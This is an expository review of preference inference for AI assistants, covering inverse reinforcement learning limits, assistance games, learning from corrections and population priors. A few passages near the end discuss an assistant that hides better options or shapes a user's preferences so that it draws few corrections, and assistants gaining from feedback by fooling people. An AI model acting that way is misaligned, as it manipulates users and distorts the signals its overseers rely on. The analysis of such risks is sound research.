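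If an assistant gives equal probability to a reward function and its reversal, every plan has an expected reward of zero. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

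Looking inside the planner might supply some of the missing information. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call through different calculations. To use that difference, an observer would need another assumption, about which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

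### Assumptions from psychology

People infer each other's wishes all the time, so some assumptions must work reasonably well, and psychology is an obvious source of them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$ and steps of a day, a person offered \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow takes the \$100, because the \$110 is worth only \$55 to them today. But \$100 in 30 days is worth \$3.23 today and \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then abandons the plan on day 30.

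The main example Evans and colleagues use is a walk to lunch past a doughnut shop. Suppose doughnuts give a reward of 6 on arrival, and a vegetarian café one step further on gives 2 on arrival and 8 a step later. Four steps before the shop, the doughnuts are worth 1.2 and the café 1.48, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café 3.67, so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone who does not foresee this change naive. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

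The assistant can apply Bayes' rule to this model to infer rewards, beliefs and the discounting parameter together from the person's choices. In one test, the person ate doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because it could explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation.

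Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. People who knew that the walker had preferred the café on earlier days gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent inferred that the walker preferred the café. That is close to the model's 0.59, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from an even split. Even close agreement with human judges would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the judges may share the model's assumptions. The model treats the detour as a sign of a real preference and the doughnuts as a lapse, but someone who thinks people should enjoy their lunch could interpret them the other way round.

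In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more general assumption, resource rationality. It treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention, such as relying on habit when planning would take too long. An assistant could then give more weight to choices that followed longer deliberation. They suggest that this assumption may avoid the impossibility result, which assuming simplicity does not. It makes the reversed planner implausible, since nobody would use scarce mental effort to find the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This second objection applies if evolution set the goal that the mental shortcuts serve, but it is weaker if the assistant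 infers each person's goal and assumes only that thinking takes time and effort.

Knowing about a bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour does not reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so an assistant that knows the person is optimistic can infer which one that is.

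### Learning the planner from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that instead attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

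Their alternative was to learn the planner. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people used six kinds of planner (optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without noise. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 policies and their true rewards to predict behaviour from rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

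They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Averaged over all 12 simulated people, the results were:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner adjusted from an optimal starting point | 86.4% |
| Softmax planner assumed | 79.7% |
| Optimal planner assumed | 67.0% |
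| Planner and rewards learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method in that row was also the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal planner, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 62.0 per cent for the method with known rewards. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that an assistant has separated a user's preferences from their mistakes.

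Shah and colleagues judged that the neural network's imprecise planning lost much more than learning biases gained. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the learned one 86.9 per cent. But their full results are more favourable to learning than this comparison suggests, because the same exact planner earned under 9 per cent for two of the noisy planners and averaged 71.9 per cent overall, compared with 89.5 for the learned planner.

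The larger obstacle for a personal assistant is that it will not have thousands of tasks in which it already knows what its user wants. It might have a few, such as journeys for which the user stated the goal in advance, but it would then have to assume that the user plans the same way in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

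One compromise is to fix some parts of the planner and learn the rest. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, argue that avoiding the impossibility result requires some assumption about what good decisions look like, though a much weaker one than perfect optimality. In their framework, a researcher might fix the goal and infer how biased a person's beliefs are. An assistant usually needs to do the reverse, using other evidence to fix the person's beliefs and then inferring their goal.

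### False beliefs and missing variables

A user who plans perfectly can still mislead the assistant if they have false beliefs about their options. Suppose the railway replaces train A with train E, which costs £30 and takes 2 hours. The traveller doesn't know about E and buys B ten times in a row. The assistant starts with even odds between $w=1$ and $w=2$ and assumes that the traveller knows about E. It therefore calculates that the traveller would buy B with probability 0.38 if $w=1$ and 0.50 if $w=2$. After ten purchases it gives $w=2$ a probability of 0.94. That probability should have stayed at 0.50, because the traveller knew of only one train and would have bought it whatever their preferences.

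The assistant can avoid this error by modelling what the traveller knows. If it starts with a 10 per cent probability that the traveller is unaware of E, the ten purchases raise that to 99.5 per cent and leave the estimate of $w$ almost unchanged. This works because a traveller who knew about E would be unlikely to make those purchases under either candidate value of $w$. A traveller with $w=10$ who knew about E would buy B all ten times with probability 0.83, so if the assistant allows for such extreme thrift, it can no longer be confident that the traveller is unaware of E. It could distinguish thrift from unawareness by mentioning train E and seeing what the traveller does next.

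People also readily consider ignorance when they explain someone's choice. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a walk that ended at the café, some suggested that the walker was heading for a noodle shop and did not know it was closed. Their model also gave this explanation substantial weight.

The assistant's own model of the situation can also be wrong. The essay *Data for IRL* describes a person who walks to one corner to collect a key and then to another to open a chest. If the record does not show whether the person has the key, maximum entropy IRL infers a nonexistent reward along the route to explain the detour. Maximum causal entropy IRL handles this case much better but does not solve the general problem.

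Social norms and temporary states, such as the effects of a drug, can also be missing variables. A traveller whose employer refuses to pay more than £30 will buy B on every work trip, so those purchases are not evidence about $w$. If the same traveller buys A at weekends, the difference suggests that something other than preference explains the weekday purchases. But the assistant has to know which trips were for work and assume that the traveller values time equally on both kinds.

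### Users who are still discovering what they like

Sometimes the user doesn't yet know their own reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres they enjoy. The viewer adjusts their choices based on the reward they experience from each film, but the service sees only the choices. After each choice, the service estimates the viewer's true reward function, and the paper studies how the total error of these estimates grows with the number of choices $T$.

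The answer depends on how the viewer learns. If the viewer is a no-regret learner, their total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option grows more slowly than $T$. The service can then do almost as well as the viewer by predicting that the viewer's last choice was the best one. If the viewer's shortfall is at most $f(T)$, the service's is at most $1+f(T)$, or $|S|+f(T)$ when there are $|S|$ states.

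But the service cannot in general learn how much the viewer likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally, so the service has no basis for choosing another genre when the thrillers run out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that, in the worst case, the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks.

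The other possibility is a viewer who follows the softmax choice model with estimated rewards that gradually approach the true ones. The service can then count how often the viewer has chosen each genre and convert the frequencies $p_t(a)$ into rewards:

$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+\text{constant},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of genres. If the viewer's own total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the service's grows only slightly faster, so its average error per choice tends to zero. The guarantee begins once the viewer has tried every genre, and it is weak for genres that the viewer rarely chooses. It also needs the correct $\beta$. A service that assumes half the true value will overestimate every difference in reward by a factor of two, however long it watches.

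The estimated preference can converge slowly compared with how long someone uses a personal assistant. A viewer with $\beta=1$ who really prefers thrillers to comedies by 1 might see no difference for the first 20 evenings and pick each half the time, then learn the truth and pick thrillers 73 per cent of the time. If the viewer's choices matched these rates exactly, the service would estimate the preference at 0.47 after 40 evenings and 0.89 after 200. Giving recent evenings more weight would reduce this lag but leave fewer choices to average over.

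Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave some cases open, including whether a service can match a softmax learner's choice probabilities with a similarly small total error. They also assume that the true reward function is fixed. A viewer who has discovered that they like thrillers can have the same viewing history as one whose taste has changed, but the early choices were mistakes only for the first viewer.

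### Whether data from more people helps

Records from other people reduce random error, but they do not remove a bias that everyone shares. If nobody has heard of train E, 10,000 travellers will all buy B, and an assistant that assumes they know about E will infer with near certainty that the whole population is thrifty. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal applies to a population as well as to one person. If one planner and many reward functions explain everyone's behaviour, the reversed planner with all the reward functions reversed explains it equally well.

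A bias can be easier to separate from preferences when it varies between people. Suppose some travellers have an app that lists train E, and the assistant knows which ones. If those with the app buy B 38 per cent of the time, the softmax choice model with $\beta=1$ implies that $w=1$ for them. The other travellers always buy B because they know of no alternative, so their purchases give no information about $w$. If having the app is unrelated to preferences, the assistant can use $w=1$ as its estimate for the travellers without it too.

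That independence is an assumption, and it is doubtful here because people who care little about time have less reason to install an app that finds faster trains. If the travellers without it really have $w=2$, the assistant will book train C for people who would prefer D. The assistant can't discover this error from more records of the same kind, because these travellers buy B whatever their $w$ is. It would need some people to have the app for a reason unrelated to how they value time, such as a railway company installing it on randomly chosen phones.

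### Whether preferences are a reward function at all

All these methods assume that a person's preferences take the form of a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they often do not. A reward for each state and action cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the state records that the person made one. Scoring options with a single number also implies that any two can be compared. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. Experiments have found such incomplete preferences.

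The softmax choice model cannot represent a person who is unable to compare two options. It interprets an even split between them as indifference, and predicts that a small improvement to one will lead the person to favour it. But if the person cannot compare the options, adding £10 to one may not change their choices.

The deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. If so, a record of choices shows the results but not the reasons, and an assistant that learns only from those results may generalise to new options in ways the person would reject. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction also helps construct preferences, so a system that satisfies whatever preferences people express may have shaped those preferences.

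The best answer is to claim only that the reward function summarises a person's choices within a particular context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that within a particular context people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another. Booking a train is such a context, so $w$ can be a good summary of how a traveller trades time for money on ordinary journeys even if it isn't permanent, and the assistant can test it against their next few bookings. The assistant has much less reason to trust $w$ when the traveller is deciding whether to visit a dying relative or where to live.

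Keeping to a narrow task does not fully answer the point about influence. If the assistant always lists the cheapest train first and the traveller tends to pick the first option, the record will show a high $w$ that the assistant partly created. The assistant could estimate and correct for this effect by randomizing the order. It would be much harder to correct for years of recommendations that had gradually changed what the traveller considers a reasonable price for an hour.

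## What an assistant learns by asking, acting and being corrected

The evidence so far has mostly been a record of choices that the user made for their own purposes. An assistant can also get evidence by asking the user a question, booking a train and seeing whether the user changes the booking, or waiting for the user to choose. The user also knows that the assistant is learning, and may choose differently for that reason. Interaction can therefore supply the one observation that would resolve an uncertainty about the user's preferences, whereas watching might just add another thousand purchases of train B. But the evidence now depends partly on what the assistant does.

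### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this situation as a game, which later work usually calls an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows, and the robot starts with a prior over it. For the traveller, $\theta$ is $w$, their trade-off between time and money.

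Both players receive the user's reward, so the user gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, with no separate reward for doing either. Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to $w=1$ and $w=2$, will see the user choose between trains A and B, and must then book C or D. With rewards measured in hours, a user with $w=1$ prefers B to A by 0.5. If they buy B, the assistant raises the probability of $w=2$ to 0.59 and books D, which is worse for them than C by 1. If they buy A, the assistant books C. The user therefore does better by buying A, giving up the equivalent of half an hour on the first journey to save the equivalent of an hour on the second.

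Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved with a similar example that ordinary expert behaviour can be the wrong way to teach. A person makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta=0.49$, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

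They also simulated 500 people with different reward functions, who each demonstrated a route on a grid to a robot running maximum entropy IRL. The robot estimated rewards more accurately and behaved better afterwards when people chose routes partly to inform it than when they simply collected the most reward. In one case, the reward-maximising route went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching route visited both good areas. But the simulated teachers knew how the robot learned, which real users rarely do. An assistant can also misread a user who is trying to teach it. A traveller who simply picks the best option buys A only if $w$ is below 2/3, so an assistant that doesn't realise a traveller bought A to teach it will think that they value time more than they do.

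Computing good strategies for both players is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, but their method considers every possible way of assigning the person an action for each value of $\theta$. With five actions and ten values, there are almost ten million combinations for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows $\theta$. Its method also allows for people who do not choose optimally.

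### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that will learn nothing more should act on its average estimate of $w$, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the final phase of their game. If it can still ask the user a question, it should compare the expected loss from booking now with the expected loss from booking after the answer.

With even odds, the assistant would book D. This is right if $w=2$ and costs the traveller 1 if $w=1$, so the expected loss is 0.5, or 30 minutes. An answer that revealed $w$ would remove the whole loss, so the assistant should ask if the interruption costs the traveller less than that. The value of such an answer depends on what the assistant has already seen:

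| Evidence so far | Probability of $w=2$ | Booking without asking | Value of learning $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | D | 30 minutes |
| One purchase of A | 0.24 | C | 29 minutes |
| Five purchases of B | 0.85 | D | 9 minutes |

Real answers are less reliable. If the traveller's answers follow the softmax choice model with $\beta=1$, asking "C or D?" is worth about 15 minutes with even odds. Asking "A or B?" is worth only 4 minutes, because both kinds of traveller usually say B. After five purchases of B, asking "A or B?" is worth nothing for this booking, because even if the traveller answered A, the probability of $w=2$ would fall only to 0.64 and the assistant would still book D.

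A question can be worth more than these figures if the answer also improves later bookings, and data from earlier users can help the assistant choose which question to ask. But training can discourage useful questions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their replies, often rewards each reply separately. A rater who sees only a clarifying question can't take into account the better booking it would have led to.

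### Learning one set of preferences across many tasks

Some of a user's preferences stay the same across tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide the reward into a task reward $R$, which varies and is known to the assistant, and a personal component $\theta$, which is fixed and unknown to it. When someone parks a car, for instance, $R$ might reward getting into the space, while $\theta$ might include courtesy towards other drivers. They assume that the person always acts optimally for $\theta+R$.

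If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ quickly by bisection. Suppose a traveller would accept a direct train over a route with a change if the direct train takes at most some unknown number of extra minutes, between 0 and 120. The assistant first offers a direct train that takes 60 minutes longer. If the traveller takes it, the assistant next tries 90, and otherwise 30. After seven choices, the remaining range is less than a minute wide. In general, the number of demonstrations grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error.

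In the home-office example, the assistant learned nothing from a known payment, because the user's choice probabilities already showed how strong each preference was. Here the user always takes the best action, so the assistant has to vary the known rewards to measure that strength.

Usually life sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues then use the following protocol:

1. The assistant sees the task and proposes a policy.
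2. If the policy loses no more than $\epsilon$ compared with the best one, the user accepts it.
3. Otherwise the user demonstrates the best policy, and the assistant has made one mistake.

The assistant keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every value of $\theta$ it still considers possible, and acts as though the centre were correct. After a mistake it knows that the user's policy beats its own under the true $\theta$, although its own looked at least as good at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The assistant draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues. If $\theta$ consists of $d$ weights between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

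$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

however many tasks there are. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this is 48 mistakes for two weights and about 1,065 for ten. These are worst-case figures for one algorithm, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ when an adversary picks the tasks.

The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the assistant will find $\theta$. If the traveller makes the same journey every day, the assistant can copy the first correction forever and learn nothing about other journeys. A new journey may then lead to a mistake, which supplies the missing information.

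The protocol is demanding because the user must notice every serious mistake and respond with optimal behaviour. *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) removes this requirement. Its robot watches a person do several tasks and receives no corrections. It is given the reward for each task, but must infer the person's general preferences and how much they care about each task relative to those preferences. For example, a robot that has watched someone struggle to bend during exercises could fetch things from low cupboards when that person cooks.

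The algorithm looks for simple rewards that make the observed behaviour as good as possible compared with alternatives. Woodworth and colleagues tested it with people doing exercises meant to prevent repetitive strain injury. Its predictions of aspects of their behaviour improved with more data, and its estimates settled after a few rounds, though settled estimates can still be wrong. Without corrections, the limit on mistakes no longer applies.

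### How assistants use corrections

An assistant can learn from a correction to a single action, without a full demonstration. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated task that resembles loading a dishwasher. A person picks up an object, a robot places it, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. The robot's model has a weight for each pairing of object and place. After a correction, the robot lowers the weight for its own placement and raises the weight for the person's.

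The robot started from weights that a neural network had learned to predict from 1,000 simulated users. Before updating these weights, it chose the right place 77.1 per cent of the time with 5 objects, 67.3 per cent with 10 and 41.2 per cent with 25. Over 20 rounds of corrections, it did about as well as a system that retrained the whole network, with far less computation. When the simulated person's preferences changed suddenly after ten rounds, its accuracy fell the least of the methods compared, but with 25 objects it recovered more slowly than the retrained network. The simulated people corrected every error at once, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with people who overlook errors or don't bother to fix them.

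The assistant must therefore decide what the lack of a correction means. Suppose it books D when it has even odds on $w$, and the traveller checks half of their bookings and changes any that are wrong. One unchanged booking then raises the probability that $w=2$ from 0.50 to 0.67, and ten raise it to 0.999. But if the traveller has stopped checking, the unchanged bookings provide no evidence about $w$.

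Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant does not know which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the user has in mind, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possibilities. The reward is 1 for each correct action and −1 for each incorrect one. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong.

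Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the user's actions and the rewards, then searches ahead using those predictions. Working with a simulated user on houses that it had not seen in training, it performed as follows:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | User's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
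| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also learned to generalise from corrections. In one case it built walls too high, and when the user removed one block, the assistant removed the others at that height. In a study, real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. This is the best evidence here that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But during training the researchers could compare every block with a known plan of the finished house, and no such plan exists for what a traveller wants.

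### Inferring preferences from conversations

Users of language-model assistants correct them in words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify users' messages from a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. It found that 26.5 per cent retried an earlier request and added some feedback, such as a complaint or a new detail. Only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction. Another 40.4 per cent were new requests, which could follow a good answer or a bad one, so a lack of feedback is as ambiguous here as it is with train bookings.

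In the first method, a model used the user's next message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply. It was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original, given a summary of that user's earlier conversations. In the second method, used for requests without feedback, the model wrote 64 replies and a second model scored them against the summary. Both methods beat the baselines on personalization and on following instructions. The baselines included training on rewrites made without the user's feedback and training on scores that ignored the user. The second method also won 77.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that benchmark measures general instruction-following, so the score is little evidence of whether replies suit a particular user.

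Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, built a more direct test from 1,000 simulated users. The users seldom state their preferences, but reveal them while doing something else. A person who wants help with an email, for instance, may mention what they like to eat. The model later has to choose the one reply out of four that suits this user, or write its own reply for other models to judge:

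| System | Multiple choice | Written replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Small model trained on the task | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Same small model, with a short written memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice test. The small model has 4 billion parameters and used a memory of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in place of a 32,000-token history. Removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly help the larger models, so their main difficulty seems to have been interpreting the relevant passage rather than finding it.

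Averaged over the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was 48.9 per cent for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user and 33.0 per cent for those that contradicted one. It was only 17.5 per cent when the model had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. Newer models may well do better. A more lasting limitation is that GPT-5 generated and checked the data, so a high score shows that a system can recover preferences as GPT-5 portrays them.

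Users do not always want an assistant to use what it knows about them. Someone who once asked for explanations suited to their profession may now want a general overview. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the reply with memories 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without 41.9 per cent. When the instructions encouraged more personalization, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent.

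The average combines very different results for different models. Users preferred replies with memories from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without them. The result therefore depends on how each model uses memories as well as on whether users want them used. Users were also inconsistent. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same side 68 per cent of the time.

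The researchers then trained a model to predict which reply a new user would prefer, based on features such as relevance and unwarranted assumptions about the user. The model was right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model acting as judge. Both figures come from 291 comparisons in which users had expressed a clear preference, so they would probably be lower where preferences were weaker.

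### When the assistant chooses what the user sees

When an assistant chooses which options a user compares, it also determines what evidence it gets about their preferences. In the memory study, a language model picked 15 pairs of replies per person from 100 candidates, favouring pairs in which memories had made a substantial difference. The preferences therefore apply to replies that memories changed a lot, and may not hold for everyday queries where the two replies are nearly the same.

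A personal assistant constantly chooses which options its user sees. Suppose it lists only train B because it expects the traveller to want the cheaper train, and the traveller buys B ten times. If the assistant treats these purchases as choices between A and B, it raises the probability of $w=2$ from 0.50 to 0.97, mistaking the effect of its own listing for evidence of thrift. This is the same error as with train E, which the traveller didn't know about.

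The assistant can correct this error by recording the options it showed each time. The ten purchases then leave the probability at 0.50. More generally, if the assistant selects options using only information in its own record, the probability of each selection is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, just as the transition probabilities do. The correction fails if the user infers something from the list, for instance that the first train is a recommendation or that no others are running.

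Recording the options prevents false confidence but does not supply the missing evidence. To get that evidence, the assistant must sometimes list A or ask the user about it. If it lists A on one journey in ten, 50 journeys give it about five informative choices, so asking directly is often quicker.

Corrections are also a selected sample, because they follow the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant chooses a bad connection, but only when the first train is on time. If the user responds by demonstrating the whole journey on another day, the first train may be late. The demonstration can then receive less reward than the assistant's attempt and never reach the point where the assistant chose badly. Amin and colleagues therefore have the user start from the situation in which the assistant went wrong, and have the assistant combine many corrections before updating its estimate.

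The assistant can also change the user's behaviour or preferences. An assistant that aims for few corrections can succeed by booking what the traveller wants, but also if the traveller stops checking, never hears of train C or comes to accept longer journeys. The record of corrections may look the same in every case. Amin and colleagues say that a bad policy the user fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. Leaving out such policies makes their protocol easier to apply, but it also gives a perfect score to an assistant that hides better options.

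Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the user's true reward rather than on feedback, which an assistant can improve by fooling people. This argument works well in Minecraft, where the assistant cannot change the plan of the house, but it is weaker for a traveller whose $w$ may rise after years of seeing mostly cheap trains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as fixed, so their game does not specify whether an assistant that could change $w$ should serve the old value or the new one.

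Newman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot's help affected people's final decisions. This is evidence that the help influenced behaviour, but not necessarily preferences, since people may accept a worse option to save effort. Newman and colleagues respond by having the robot keep tracking the person's goals. This helps when preferences change for other reasons, but a robot that adapts quickly will also follow preferences it has created.

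Jiang and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, a written memory that users can read and correct. A traveller can delete the entry "prefers the cheapest train" if it is wrong, but is less likely to object if the assistant has gradually made it true. To detect such a change, a company could give the assistant to randomly chosen travellers and later compare their choices with other travellers' choices from the same full list of trains. This would estimate the average shift in $w$, but not how much any one traveller had changed.

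## Using other people's behaviour as a starting estimate

A new user has made few choices, but an assistant may have records of thousands of other people who faced similar ones. It can fit one reward function to everyone, fit a separate one for each user from that user's choices alone, or fit separate ones while pulling each towards the estimate for the population. Statisticians call the last approach partial pooling.

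### One reward function for everyone, or one each

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a route model that comes close to using one reward function for everyone. The model divides the world into regions and gives all drivers in a region the same rewards. Models trained on one region predicted routes less well in others, which suggests that preferences vary from place to place.

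Pooling everyone's trips works well for learning facts about the roads. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for it, which cancelled the error. One driver's trips would rarely be enough to find such mistakes.

The model works less well for predicting what a particular driver wants. Worldwide, its preferred route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for the fastest route adjusted by hand-set penalties. Differences between drivers probably explain some of the misses, though the results do not show how many. The paper suggests personalisation as future work.

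In the train example, suppose $w$ is normally distributed across users, with mean 1 and variance 0.25. An assistant that uses $w=1$ for everyone always books train C, which is wrong for the quarter of users whose $w$ is above 4/3. More data would make its estimate of the average more precise but would not fix this error.

Fitting each user separately avoids this error but makes a larger one when the record is short. With $\beta=1$, an estimate of $w$ from $n$ choices between trains A and B has a variance of roughly

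$$\frac{1}{n\times 1.5^2\times P(\text{A})\,P(\text{B})},$$

which is $4.2/n$ for a user with $w=2$. After four purchases the variance is about 1, four times the variance of $w$ in the whole population. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 85 purchases, or about 21 choices between trains C and D, which are more informative because twice as much money is at stake.

Developers of language models face the same dilemma. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate reward model for each user overfits the few comparisons that user has made, while a shared model misses individual preferences.

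### The argument for partial pooling

The case for partial pooling has three premises:

1. People's reward functions are similar enough for one person's to be evidence about another's.
2. The user's own record is too short to determine their reward function accurately.
3. The user resembles the people in the other records.

*Data for IRL* supports the similarity premise with the example that nearly everyone objects to hurting people unnecessarily, so an assistant does not need to relearn this from each user. It also notes that values differ, such as between a Silicon Valley programmer and an Indian farmer, and describes this part of the argument as armchair reasoning. Partial pooling can be used even when people are not nearly alike, but it helps most when they differ by less than the error in an estimate made from one person's choices. The assistant can measure both quantities.

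The assistant can also check whether the user's record is short. Even a ten-year customer may have a short useful record, because old choices become less relevant as preferences change.

Resemblance is the hardest premise to check. It means that the assistant, before seeing the user's choices, has no reason to expect the user's $w$ to come from a different distribution than other people's. The assistant cannot check this from other people's records if the user is not in them. If the records all come from business travellers, for example, they may predict a student's preferences poorly.

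### Deriving the population prior

The population prior is a probability distribution over users' reward functions, learned from other users and used as the starting estimate for a new one. Let $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ be the mean and variance of $w$ across users, and let $\hat w$ be the estimate from the new user's own choices, with sampling variance $\sigma^2$. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves:

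$$P(w\mid\hat w)\propto \exp\Big\{-\frac{(w-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big\}\exp\Big\{-\frac{(\hat w-w)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big\}.$$

The product peaks where $(w-\mu)/\tau^2=(\hat w-w)/\sigma^2$. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w^*=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat w-\mu).$$

The assistant starts at the population mean and moves part of the way towards the estimate based on the user's own behaviour. It moves further if people's preferences vary a lot or if the user's record is informative.

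Suppose the user's own choices suggest $w=2$. If their sampling variance is 1, the fraction is $0.25/1.25=0.2$, and the estimate is 1.2. If it is 0.05, the fraction is $0.25/0.30=0.83$, and the estimate is 1.83. The table compares the three approaches, with the average squared error over users drawn from this population:

| Approach | Estimate, variance 1 | Average error | Estimate, variance 0.05 | Average error |
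|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $w$ for everyone | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Separate estimate | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Partial pooling | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.83 | 0.04 |

Partial pooling has the lowest average error in both cases, although it can do worse for users far from the mean. It is only slightly better than treating everyone alike when the record is short, and only slightly better than ignoring other people when the record is long. Pooling also affects which train the assistant books. The user's own choices give an estimate of $w=2$ in both cases, but the pooled estimate is 1.2 with the short record, so the assistant books train C, and 1.83 with the long one, so it books train D.

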